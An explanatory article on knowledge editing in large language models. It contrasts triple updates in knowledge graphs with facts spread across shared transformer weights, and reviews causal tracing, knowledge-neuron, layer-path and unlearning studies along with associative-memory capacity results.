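# Why knowledge in large language models is distributed and entangled, and why that makes targeted editing hard

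## How a fact is stored in a knowledge graph and in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. After training on a very large collection of text, it can answer many factual questions. For example, given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns "Paris" a high probability. Any knowledge behind that answer is in the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training. Some of this knowledge is wrong from the start, and more of it goes out of date. Training a new model is expensive, so researchers look for ways to change single facts in an existing one. This field is called knowledge editing or model editing.

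Changing one fact in a language model without changing anything else is hard. Comparing the model with a knowledge graph, where the same edit is easy, helps explain why.

### Changing a fact in a knowledge graph

A triple is a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A knowledge graph is a database of triples. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) reports that people still argue over the exact definition, and defines the term broadly as a graph of data about the real world in which nodes stand for entities and edges for relations. The phrase goes back at least to 1972, but its present use dates from 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Wikidata is a large, open, volunteer-built example, and many companies keep private knowledge graphs for search or product recommendations.

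Suppose France moved its capital to Lyon. (Researchers like made-up changes of this sort, because a correct answer afterwards can only come from the edit.) In W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, part of the web's standard for such data, a graph is simply a set of triples. So if G is the old graph, the new one is

G′ = (G \ {(France, capital, Paris)}) ∪ {(France, capital, Lyon)}

that is, the old set without one member and with another added. The standard update language, which W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Update* sets out, has commands for both halves. A worked example in OpenCitations' *UPDATE queries* changes the title of a journal article: one part of the command finds the article by its old title, another deletes that title, and a third inserts the revised one. The same pattern would serve for France. Every other triple is the same afterwards as before, and nobody has to test for this,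 since it follows from what taking one member out of a set means.

Many consequences of the change also need no separate edit. A query for the river that flows through France's capital uses the new triple and returns the Rhône. Problems arise when consequences have been stored. In an example from Hogan and colleagues, a program can infer that Santiago is a city from "Santiago is the capital of Chile" and the rule "all capitals are cities". Systems that must answer quickly often compute all such conclusions in advance and store them with the facts that people entered. After the move to Lyon, some of the stored conclusions depend on a triple that no longer exists.

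Removing derived facts after a deletion takes more work than adding new ones. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) explains that a fact may have several derivations, so the system must check whether any of them still holds. If the conclusion that Paris is a seat of government came only from the deleted triple, the system must remove it, but it keeps the conclusion that Paris is a city because other facts still imply it. One widely used algorithm, Delete/Rederive, first removes everything that depends on the deleted fact and then restores whatever still follows from what remains. Another counts the derivations of each fact and deletes the fact when the count reaches zero, but it cannot handle recursive rules, under which facts may support each other in a circle. In an example that Hu and colleagues construct, deriving the facts takes a number of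 steps proportional to n, while checking them after a deletion takes a number proportional to n². *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) gives the extreme case, in which someone deletes every fact. Starting again from nothing would then take no work, but Delete/Rederive still removes the conclusions one at a time.

*Updating RDFS ABoxes and TBoxes in SPARQL* considers an odder case, a family graph that contains the fact that Joe has a parent and, derived from it, the fact that Joe is a child. If a user deletes only the derived fact, it still follows from the remaining premise and rule, and existing databases differ in how they handle this. Where no rule exists, the database updates nothing automatically, so a manually entered fact such as (France, population of capital, 2.1 million) stays until a person notices it.

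Although a knowledge graph does not automatically stay consistent, each fact in it has a known place, and any rules it has show explicitly which facts depend on which others.

### What a language model computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. The input is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes along the way, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights stay the same until someone trains or edits the model.

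Researchers call the vector at each position, as it passes up through the layers, the residual stream. In the account of Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, which describes a tool for inspecting edits, every block of the network reads from this vector and adds its own output back into it. Each layer has two such blocks. Attention moves information between positions: at the last word of "The capital of France is", it forms a weighted sum of vectors that come from the tokens so far, and this is how information about "France" and "capital" can reach the place where the answer has to appear. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) then works on every position separately. It computes

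MLP(x) = W_down · f(W_upᵀ · x)

where x is the residual stream vector. The matrix W_up compares x with a large number of patterns, the function f mostly passes on the strong matches and damps the rest, and W_down turns the result into a vector of the same length as x, which the model adds to the stream.

Many researchers describe the MLP layer as a store of keys and values. In one reading, each column of W_up is a key, and the corresponding column of W_down is the value that the layer adds, in proportion to how well the key matches the input. In another, which Benz and colleagues also set out, the whole list of match strengths is the key and W_down maps it to a value, so one layer has infinitely many possible keys. Neither reading gives each fact its own slot, as the word "store" suggests. Many columns respond to the same input, their values add up, and the next layer works on the sum.

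After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model computes probabilities from these scores. Applying the same matrix to vectors from the middle layers gives a rough view of the answer as it forms. Benz and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, and the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". No token related to South Africa appeared among the ten highest-scoring until layer 39, where "Cape" ranked eighth. Three layers later, after dozens of blocks had added to the same vector, "South" ranked first.

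The weights get their values from training. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the training program computes the loss L = −log p, which is large when the model gave the right token little chance. It then works out, for each weight w, how the loss would change if w moved slightly, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

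w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with a small number η that sets the size of the step. Then comes more text, over and over.

A language model learns facts such as (France, capital, Paris) from text alone, without supervision from any outside source of facts (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*). When a training passage reads "The capital of France is Paris", the training step makes "Paris" slightly more likely at that point by making small changes to weights all over the network. The next passages may be about tax law or volcanoes, and they shift the same weights again. No training step assigns the fact a location, and ordinary training keeps no record of which weights changed because of it. As *A Philosophy of Model Editing* (ICLR Blogposts) notes, a model, unlike a database, has no slot to erase.

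### Distributed, redundant, entangled

Writers often describe this by calling a model's knowledge "distributed", but they use the word for several properties that can occur independently, so it helps to distinguish them.

A fact is *distributed* if its recall depends on many weights, often in several layers. It is *redundant* if more than one set of components can produce it, so the model can still give the old answer after one set fails or is changed. Two or more facts are *entangled* if they depend on the same weights or on overlapping directions in the activations, so changing one tends to change the others. These properties are matters of degree. Most weights have a tiny effect on most answers, so anyone measuring which weights a fact depends on must first decide how large an effect counts.

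A company might split each record of its database across five servers and keep a second full copy on five more. Each fact is then distributed, because reading it takes five servers, and redundant, because either group of five is enough. Editing a fact is still easy, because an index lists where all the pieces are and the software updates each one.

A spreadsheet can have the opposite character, with facts that are local but entangled. Suppose one cell contains the number 20, and the formulas for the tax on books and the tax on wine both read from it. Each tax rate is stored in a single, known place, but editing that cell to lower the tax on books also lowers the tax on wine. A better index would not help, because someone has to split the cell in two before either rate can be changed separately.

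The idea of storing knowledge this way is much older than language models. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) defined a scheme in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. They saw this combination of spread and sharing as a strength. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically predict the same of gorillas, because the two animals have similar patterns and the changed connections serve both. When the items are unrelated, this effect is unwelcome and is called interference. Giving the items patterns at right angles to each other prevents interference entirely, but it also prevents the generalization.

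They also valued tolerance of damage. In a small network that linked 20 letter strings to arbitrary meanings, removing one of the 20 middle units typically raised the error rate slightly for several words rather than wiping out any single one. When they added noise to the connections, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%, and retraining restored it much faster than the network had first learned. Even words they left out of the retraining partly recovered. This tolerance helps a memory survive accidental damage, but it is a disadvantage when someone wants to remove a particular fact.

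Large language models are far bigger and work differently in many respects, so the 1986 results are at most a hint about them. Still, separating the terms lets us ask more precisely why an edit to a language model goes wrong. The fact may be spread over many weights, other facts may depend on those same weights, or there may be no index showing where those weights are.

Editing is probably hard more because facts share weights than because each fact is spread across many of them. Ordinary training adjusts many weights together, so it can change a fact that is spread out. A modest number of training steps on "The capital of France is Lyon" will usually produce the new answer, without an index of where the fact is stored. But according to *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), plain further training alters the weights without constraint and so risks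 losing knowledge worth keeping. This does not prove that sharing is the main obstacle, because a good index might still find weights that only the one fact needs, if there are any. ICLR Blogposts also argue that models encode knowledge redundantly across many layers, so a single update rarely blocks every route to the old answer. This is an argument, not a measurement, but if it is right, an edit could fail even where no other fact shares the weights.

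### Four tests of an edit

A weight edit is a computed change to a model's existing weights, meant to replace one fact and leave the rest unchanged. Other methods leave the weights as they are and fetch new facts from an outside store. Wang and colleagues write the intended change as (s, r, o → o*), where the subject s and relation r stay the same and the object o becomes o*. The four usual tests are shown below for the edit (France, capital, Paris → Lyon).

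| Test | Example prompt after the edit | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "The capital of France is", the prompt on which the edit was based | Lyon |
| Generalization | "France is governed from its capital city, which is" | Lyon |
| Locality | "The capital of Italy is" | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | "The river that flows through the capital of France is the" | Rhône (or Saône) |

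The score on each test is the share of prompts that pass. If f(x) is the original model's answer to prompt x and f*(x) is the edited model's answer, locality is the share of unrelated prompts for which f*(x) = f(x). An unchanged answer passes even if it is wrong, so a model that named Sydney as the capital of Australia before the edit passes if it still does. Portability covers consequences that follow from the new fact by reasoning, and Wang and colleagues describe two common kinds. One combines the new fact with another the model already has, as in the river example. The other reverses the relation, so that the edited model should now complete "Lyon is the capital of" with "France".

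The names for these properties vary between papers, which can mislead readers. Wang and colleagues call reliability "accuracy" and generalization "generality". Benz and colleagues use "specificity" for leaving other facts alone and "locality" for confining an edit to a small part of the weights. A confined edit can still change other facts, as when changing a single cell in the spreadsheet also alters a second tax rate.

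A knowledge graph passes the locality test by construction, and the generalization test barely applies to it, because a query refers to France by an identifier rather than by wording that can vary. For a language model, only testing can show whether an edit meets either standard. No one can try every unrelated prompt, so any locality score depends on the sample. Some researchers pick prompts that resemble the edited one, and a high score on those is much stronger evidence of locality than the same score on prompts about a distant topic, such as volcanoes.

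Locality and portability can also conflict. In Wang and colleagues' formal objective, the edited model must answer exactly as before on every prompt outside the scope of the edit, and the scope consists of prompts that ask for the edited subject and relation. Read literally, this means the answer to the question about the river should stay "Seine", while portability requires "Rhône". Testers avoid the conflict by choosing locality prompts that the new fact plainly does not affect. Someone has to decide by hand which prompts those are, because a language model, unlike a graph with written rules, has no list of which facts follow from which.

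## In what sense knowledge is distributed

Training produces no index of a model's facts, but it might be possible to build one by studying the trained model, and researchers have been trying since about 2021. Some report that a fact, or factual knowledge in general, is stored in a small part of the network, while others find it spread over many layers. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because "the fact is stored here" can mean at least three different things, each tested by a different kind of experiment.

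### Three claims about where a fact is

*Representational localization* is the claim that a fact can be read from a small part of the model. The usual test is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from the activations there. *Causal localization* is the claim that intervening on a small part changes the answer. For example, a researcher might overwrite one layer's activations while the model processes "The capital of France is" and check whether the output is still "Paris". *Editable localization* is the claim that changing the weights in a small part changes the fact and little else. The test is to make the edit and score it for reliability, generalization and locality.

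Each claim can be true of a part of the model that didn't supply the fact. Suppose that layer 5 alone turns the vector for "France" into one that contains "Paris", and that layers 6 to 20 only pass this information along. A probe will find Paris in any of those later layers, and overwriting the vector in any of them will change the answer. An engineer could also change the weights of layer 20 so that Paris becomes Lyon whenever the subject is France. That edit might score well on all three measures, but the weights in layer 5 that produce "Paris" would be unchanged.

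Whether a fact is stored in a small part of a model also depends on how we define a small part. One layer out of 32 is a small share of a model's depth, but in a model with eight billion parameters it contains roughly 200 million weights. And a fact that looks scattered over many neurons may be compact when described in terms of directions, because models represent features as directions that span many neurons (superposition).

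Once a model has processed "France", a single vector often contains much of the information it can produce about France. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations an approximately linear transformation of the vector at the subject's last token is enough to recover the object. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used the vector at the same position to estimate how much knowledge a model has about an entity before it generates any text. But the model computes this vector afresh every time, from weights that could be in any of the layers below. An edit has to change weights, and reading the vector does not show which ones.

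### Key-value memories and knowledge neurons

The idea that facts are in the MLP layers owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), whose *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* proposed reading these layers as stores of keys and values. In that reading the layer's formula, W_down · f(W_upᵀ · x), becomes a sum over key-value pairs:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where kᵢ is the i-th row of W_upᵀ (the same numbers as the i-th column of W_up) and vᵢ is the i-th column of W_down. To see what the keys respond to, they took a sample of keys from a trained model and looked up the training passages that matched each one most strongly. People who read the passages could usually name something they had in common, often a shared word or phrase in the lower layers and a shared topic higher up. Multiplying a value by the model's output matrix turns it into a set of next-token probabilities,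 and in the upper layers these tended to fit the words that followed the matching passages.

This evidence was about patterns, which are much broader than facts. A key that responds to passages about television programmes contributes to thousands of facts.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts. A neuron here is one of the match strengths f(kᵢ · x). They worked with BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in a text. To score a neuron, they raised its activation in small steps from zero to its usual value aᵢ and added up the effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

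score(i) = aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(α aᵢ)/∂aᵢ dα

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. In a few case studies, the paper also updated or deleted facts by changing the corresponding columns of W_down.

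In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how specific such neurons are in BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. They found that the same scoring method also picks out neurons for grammatical patterns. Suppressing or boosting the neurons usually shifted the probabilities of the answers without changing which answer was most likely. If a fact were stored only in a handful of neurons, suppressing them should remove the answer. The result suggests that each of these neurons contributes to the answer, along with many others.

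### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a test of causal localization that many later studies have copied. For the prompt "The capital of France is", causal tracing runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the program records the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "France", so that "Paris" becomes much less likely.
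3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the program puts back one piece of the clean run, such as the output of a particular MLP layer at the word "France".

The effect of that piece is the probability it recovers:

effect = P(Paris | noise, one activation restored) − P(Paris | noise)

Repeating the last run for every layer and position maps where the information passes through. Meng and colleagues found especially strong effects in the MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject. They proposed that these layers retrieve facts about the subject, and built an editing method, ROME, that changes the weights of one such layer. The edits often worked, which seemed to confirm the map.

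Tracing restores activations, so it finds places that information passes through, which in the imaginary model would include all the layers from 6 to 20. ROME shows that changing the weights at one such place can change the answer, but neither experiment shows that the original answer came from those weights.

### Choosing a layer to edit

A layer's tracing score for a fact is almost no help in predicting how well an edit to that layer will change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the tracing scores of MLP layers with the success of edits to the same layers. Which layer was edited predicted success far better than the layer's tracing score did. This is evidence against the idea that tracing finds the best place to change a fact.

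One possible explanation was that tracing restores a true answer hidden by noise, whereas editing usually inserts a false one. So Hase and colleagues also tried a form of editing they called Fact Forcing, which matches the tracing set-up by training the model to give the original answer despite the noise. Tracing scores were then somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer still mattered much more. Because this result concerns differences between individual facts, tracing averaged over many facts might still identify a generally useful region to edit.

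Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Is Editable*, varied the depth of edits made with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes several MLP layers together. They edited five layers at a time and found that the choice of starting layer had little effect on success. They concluded that knowledge is distributed across the network. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because an edit can override a fact in layers the fact didn't come from, as the edit to layer 20 did. It does show that a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was stored.

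Studies of real models are limited because nobody has a complete list of what the model learned. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model, with six blocks and 31 million parameters, entirely on artificial triples. In their basic data set, each of 120,000 subjects had six relations, and the object for each relation was drawn at random from 400 possibilities. Subjects, relations and objects had separate vocabularies, so no word could have two roles. The trained model got about 95% of the triples right, and after an edit the researchers could check the other triples directly.

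They edited the model by training it further on the changed triple, mixed with triples that were meant to stay the same. They tried every combination of the six blocks, updating the MLP layers, the attention layers or both. Training only the MLP or only the attention layers of a single block was enough to change one fact, or ten, while keeping accuracy on the rest. For one fact, training fewer blocks generally did less damage. With ten facts, the choice of block mattered more, and the best results came from training the first or last MLP layer, or the last attention layer. Giving every subject the same object for one relation was much harder, and left the model with only 70–80% accuracy on the other relations.

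Iofinova and Alistarh also ran a version of causal tracing on this model. It indicated the first block as the place for a ROME edit, and ROME did work best there. With ordinary further training, however, editing the final blocks preserved more of the other facts, and the tracing results had largely failed to indicate this. The best place to edit therefore depended on the editing method as well as on the fact. They also found no sign that the model kept different relations in different layers, even though the triples were independent of one another. A six-block model trained on random triples may well organise its knowledge differently from a large model trained on text, but these results do show that one layer can be enough for an edit even when many other layers would also have been enough.

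### Following a fact through the layers

All these studies look for a good place to intervene. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers a model needs, in combination, to recall a fact. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they selected 2,000 prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact data set, all with one-token answers that the model got right. Their running example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

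An intervention called "lock" finds the layer after which the subject needs no more processing. It takes the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copies them into all the higher layers, replacing what those layers would have received at these positions. If the model still answers "German", further processing at these positions wasn't essential to the answer. The earliest layer that passed this test averaged 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, though for some facts it was as late as 15 or 20.

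The other intervention, "isolate", finds out which of the layers up to that point are necessary. It needs a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the model says "English". The program then runs the Merkel prompt but lets only a chosen set of layers, α₁ < α₂ < … < αₖ, work on Merkel's vectors. Each chosen layer passes its output directly to the next, so if e stands for the subject's initial vectors and L for the computation of a layer, the result is

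h = L_αₖ( … L_α₂( L_α₁(e) ) … )

The layers in between receive the vectors from the Gates run. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need what those layers normally compute about Merkel.

Testing every possible set of layers would take too long, so Hochman and colleagues searched step by step, each time jumping over as many layers as possible. In their example, a jump from the initial vectors to layer 5 produces "English", so it skips too much. A jump to layer 4 still gives "German", so layer 4 is on the path. The next successful jump goes from there to layer 8. The search stops when locking the latest output gives the right answer.

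To look for alternatives, they ran the search again and let it continue past the point "lock" had found. The table shows both sets of results. The path lengths count the embedding layer, which supplies the initial vectors, so an average of 5.91 means about five transformer layers.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
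| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

For most facts, then, several layers have to act on the subject, but most layers do not. For about a third of the prompts in each model, at least one way of joining the start of a main path to the end of the alternative one also worked. The final vector on the path was often not enough by itself. When the program supplied only that vector to the higher layers and gave the lower ones the Gates vectors, LLaMA lost the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. The model apparently also uses earlier stages of the computation when it processes later words in the prompt.

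The Gates vectors might disturb the model and so create the paths they are meant to reveal. Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without them, feeding the skipped layers a copy of Merkel's own vectors from the latest layer on the path. The main paths had almost the same average lengths as before, 5.88 and 7.92. The alternative paths needed similar numbers of layers but ended a few layers later, so their exact position depends partly on the method.

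The search probably misses many alternative paths because it takes the longest jump at each step, so the true amount of redundancy may be higher. But Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these deeper layers for the subject when nobody interferes. They may be "degenerate remnants of the training process". Even an unused path could matter for editing if it took over once an edit had blocked the main one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) report something similar. When they disabled one component of a model, others partly made up for the loss. The 2026 experiments changed only activations, so it remains untested whether the alternative paths respond to weight edits in this way.

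The method also identifies only whole layers, not individual weights. A fact whose path has five layers might depend on a few hundred weights in each layer or on most of them. A layer can also be necessary without containing any part of the fact. By Hochman and colleagues' definition, a layer on the path may extract information from its weights, prepare the subject's vector for extraction by another layer, or convert the result into a usable form. Their conclusion that the information is spread over the parameters of several layers is plausible, but the experiment shows more directly that *recall* takes several layers. This would also help explain Hase and colleagues' result, since an edit could succeed at any step that recall depends on, wherever the fact is stored.

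### Located layers compared with random ones

For factual knowledge, two studies from 2026 found that updating only the layers picked out by tracing worked better than updating the same number of random layers, although the margins were very different. If every layer were equally involved in every fact, the choice of layers would make no difference.

Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) report the larger difference in *Where Identity Lives*, a study of unlearning in models that process both images and text. They fine-tuned the models on information about invented people, then tried to remove what the models had learned about some of them. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they ranked the MLP layers by causal tracing and updated only seven of its 28 layers. The table gives the percentage of answers that still contained the right fact.

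| Layers updated | People to forget | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| MLP, strongest tracing effect | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| MLP, middling tracing effect | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLP, weakest tracing effect | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| MLP, chosen at random | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention, near its own tracing peak | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Updating the MLP layers with the strongest causal effect was the only approach that produced substantial forgetting while keeping good performance on everyone else. When the random layers were updated, the model lost almost everything. The attention layers also had a clear peak in the tracing results, but updating them hardly reduced the unwanted answers, so a strong causal effect was not enough to make a layer a good place for an update.

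Ko and colleagues also tested storage more directly than tracing can. In another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, they copied weights from the version that had learned about the invented people into the one that had not. Copying only the MLP weights recovered about 80% of the improvement from copying both MLP and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights recovered 58%. These figures total well over 100%, which suggests that some of the knowledge was available from either kind of layer. The gain per layer was largest from layer 8 to layer 15, which overlaps the region found by tracing for questions about faces.

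This is good evidence that some layers matter more than others, but it has limits. The results come from a single run. The models had learned the facts in a short burst of further training, and as Ko and colleagues point out, facts that appear many times on the web may have less sharply defined locations. The aim was also to suppress answers, which may or may not erase the knowledge, while a weight edit has to replace the old answer with a new one. The collapse after random updates may reflect how fragile those layers are as much as where the facts were.

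Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found a much smaller advantage. They selected weight matrices by searching for the part of the network that matters most for a task, and compared updating these with updating the same number of random ones. One task was to forget hazardous biological knowledge, measured by the share of wrong answers on a multiple-choice test. Updating the selected matrices gave a score of 0.736, against 0.716 for random ones and 0.685 for updating everything. Guessing among the four options would give 0.75, so there was little room for a bigger gap. Accuracy on unrelated questions was also slightly higher with the selected matrices, at 0.457 against 0.441 with random ones.

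For arithmetic, however, the located matrices had no substantial advantage over random ones. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the components that matter for a task shift as training changes the weights, so locations found in the original model become outdated during the update. The shift is larger in attention layers, which matter more for arithmetic, than in the MLP layers, which factual knowledge depends on heavily. When they instead located components by analysing the model after an unrestricted training run, those components did much better on arithmetic. They call the apparent success of such methods an "illusion of effectiveness", because researchers have mostly tested them on factual tasks, where the original locations stay fairly accurate. This is a serious objection to locating skills this way. For facts, it suggests that location is a useful but imperfect guide.

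Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught invented facts to LLaMA 3.1 8B using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small corrections to them. They compared training corrections to an early, a middle or a late quarter of the layers with training corrections to all of them. After training on the late layers, the model correctly answered 52.1% of direct and reworded questions and 63.1% of questions that applied the fact in a new way. After training on the early layers, it correctly answered 32.4% and 20.4%. In all four of the other models they tried, training on the late layers also led to higher scores than training on the early layers on questions that applied the fact in a new way.

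Recall happens in earlier layers. Hochman and colleagues found that the same LLaMA model typically finishes its work on the subject by about layer 5, far below the last quarter. The findings are compatible, because a late layer can still change the answer at the end of the prompt, but the layers where the model recalls old facts would have been a bad place to add new ones. Training all the layers gave the best results, at 89.6% and 82.0%, though the model then applied the new facts more often where they did not belong. Ramnauth and Scassellati warn that their results do not show isolated modules for different kinds of learning.

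### Which sense of "distributed" has support

The strongest evidence concerns how layers recall facts. For most of the facts tested in the two 8B models, no single layer could turn the subject's initial vectors into a form that yields the answer. Knowledge is distributed in this sense, and the idea that each fact has its own slot in one MLP layer is too simple. It is much less certain that the fact itself, and not just the processing around it, is divided among the weights of those layers. The weight-copying experiment supports such a division for facts learned in further training, since the gain built up over a range of layers.

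Knowledge can be distributed without being evenly spread. A typical main path used about five of LLaMA's 32 layers, and when Ko and colleagues tried to remove facts, the results depended heavily on which MLP layers they chose. There is good evidence for redundancy in what a model can do when researchers intervene, but not yet in what it does in ordinary use.

Editing a single layer is often enough to change a fact, but usually many different layers would work. Even a successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the old fact.

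No study appears to have tried reading, intervening on and editing the same facts in the same model, which would be necessary to see how far the three kinds of location coincide. The experiments also don't show how many weights within a layer a fact needs. Listing the most important layers for factual knowledge seems feasible for some models, but an index for safe editing would have to list the weights that serve only a single fact, such as (France, capital, Paris), and such weights may not exist.

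## Why facts share weights

A network could keep separate weights for every fact, but it could then store far fewer facts. The simplest mathematical model of a memory shows why, and also shows how changing one fact can affect unrelated ones.

### Three facts in two dimensions

A linear associative memory is a single matrix W that maps keys to values. Each fact i has a key kᵢ, a vector that stands for the question, and a value vᵢ, a vector that stands for the answer. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace the usual construction to work by Teuvo Kohonen in 1972. It adds one term to the matrix for each fact:

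W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Multiplying W by a key reads the memory. If every key has length 1, the result is

W kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ

The dot product kᵢ · kⱼ measures how much two keys overlap, and it is 0 when they are at right angles. If every pair of keys is at right angles, the second term is 0 and the memory returns exactly vⱼ.

In two dimensions, at most two keys can be at right angles to each other. Let k₁ = (1, 0) stand for the capital of France, k₂ = (0, 1) for the author of *Hamlet* and k₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for the chemical symbol for gold. All three keys have length 1, but the third overlaps with both of the others.

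| Key | What the memory returns |
|---|---|
| k₁ (capital of France) | v₁ + 0.6 v₃ |
| k₂ (author of *Hamlet*) | v₂ + 0.8 v₃ |
| k₃ (symbol for gold) | v₃ + 0.6 v₁ + 0.8 v₂ |

The first column of W is v₁ + 0.6 v₃ and the second is v₂ + 0.8 v₃, so neither column stores only the fact about gold. The memory can still return the right answer to all three questions, because that answer only has to score higher than the others. If the three values have length 1 and are at right angles to each other (they can have more dimensions than the keys), then reading with k₃ gives "Au" a score of 1, "Shakespeare" 0.8 and "Paris" 0.6.

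To change gold's symbol to v₃*, we could add (v₃* − v₃)k₃ᵀ to the matrix. The output for gold then changes as intended, but the output for France also shifts by 0.6 times the same amount, and the output for *Hamlet* by 0.8 times. A cleverer update could move the damage around but not avoid it. Since k₃ = 0.6 k₁ + 0.8 k₂, every possible matrix satisfies

W k₃ = 0.6 W k₁ + 0.8 W k₂

Any change to the output for gold must therefore change the output for France, *Hamlet*, or both, although a small change may leave the top answers the same.

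### Small overlaps in many dimensions

Real models have much more space. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√d in size. The residual stream of LLaMA 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so random unit vectors would typically overlap by about 1/64. Only d directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d.

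An overlap of 1/64 does little harm by itself, but each reading of the memory picks up a little of every other fact, and these errors add up. Barnfield and colleagues give a rough calculation for n facts with random keys and values in d dimensions. The right answer scores about 1. The score of a wrong answer is a sum of about n terms, each around 1/d in size and as likely to be negative as positive. Most of these terms cancel, so the total is typically around √n/d. With 100,000 facts in 4,096 dimensions, the total is about 0.08.

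But there are also n − 1 wrong answers, and the right one must beat the highest-scoring of them. The highest score is about √(2 log n) times the typical one, using the natural logarithm. Setting it equal to 1 gives

d² = 2n log n

Barnfield and colleagues prove that this is the exact threshold when d is very large. A matrix that gives the right answer for all n facts almost certainly exists if d² is clearly above 2n log n, and almost certainly doesn't if d² is clearly below it. They build such a matrix by using Kohonen's sum for most of the facts and reserving a small part of the matrix to correct the wrong answers.

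For d = 4,096, the formula gives roughly 630,000 facts in a matrix of 16.8 million weights, or about 27 weights per fact. If the keys had to be at exact right angles, the same matrix could hold only 4,096 facts. Letting the keys overlap increases its capacity about 150-fold, but every fact then slightly affects the reading of every other.

Beyond this limit, the memory can still be useful. Barnfield and colleagues show that the right answer may stay near the top of the ranking even when it no longer comes first, and they suggest that later layers could then pick it out. Recall in language models usually takes several layers, but not necessarily for this reason.

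### What an MLP layer can hold

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved less exact results for a wider range of memories. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a linear memory with d² weights can store about d² associations, and an MLP layer with m neurons and 2md weights can store about md. Capacity therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. When they trained small memories of both kinds, the maximum number of associations each could learn with 99% accuracy grew as the theory predicted.

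In their construction for the MLP layer, the nonlinear step in effect raises each overlap to a power. Squaring an overlap of 1/64 reduces it to 1/4,096, so each unrelated fact interferes much less. This lets the layer store more associations than a d × d matrix when m is larger than d, but the keys still overlap.

A memory with no overlap is possible, but it needs many more parameters. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes an MLP layer in which every word has a vector at right angles to all the others. The layer reserves three neurons for each possible pair of subject and answer, whether or not any relation connects them. An engineer could change one fact by altering only the neurons for two pairs, the subject with its old answer and the subject with its new one. But with 1,000 subjects, 1,000 possible answers and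 ten relations, the layer would need three million neurons to store only 10,000 facts. Huang and colleagues note that overlapping vectors need far fewer parameters, and that the number needed is nearly proportional to the number of facts.

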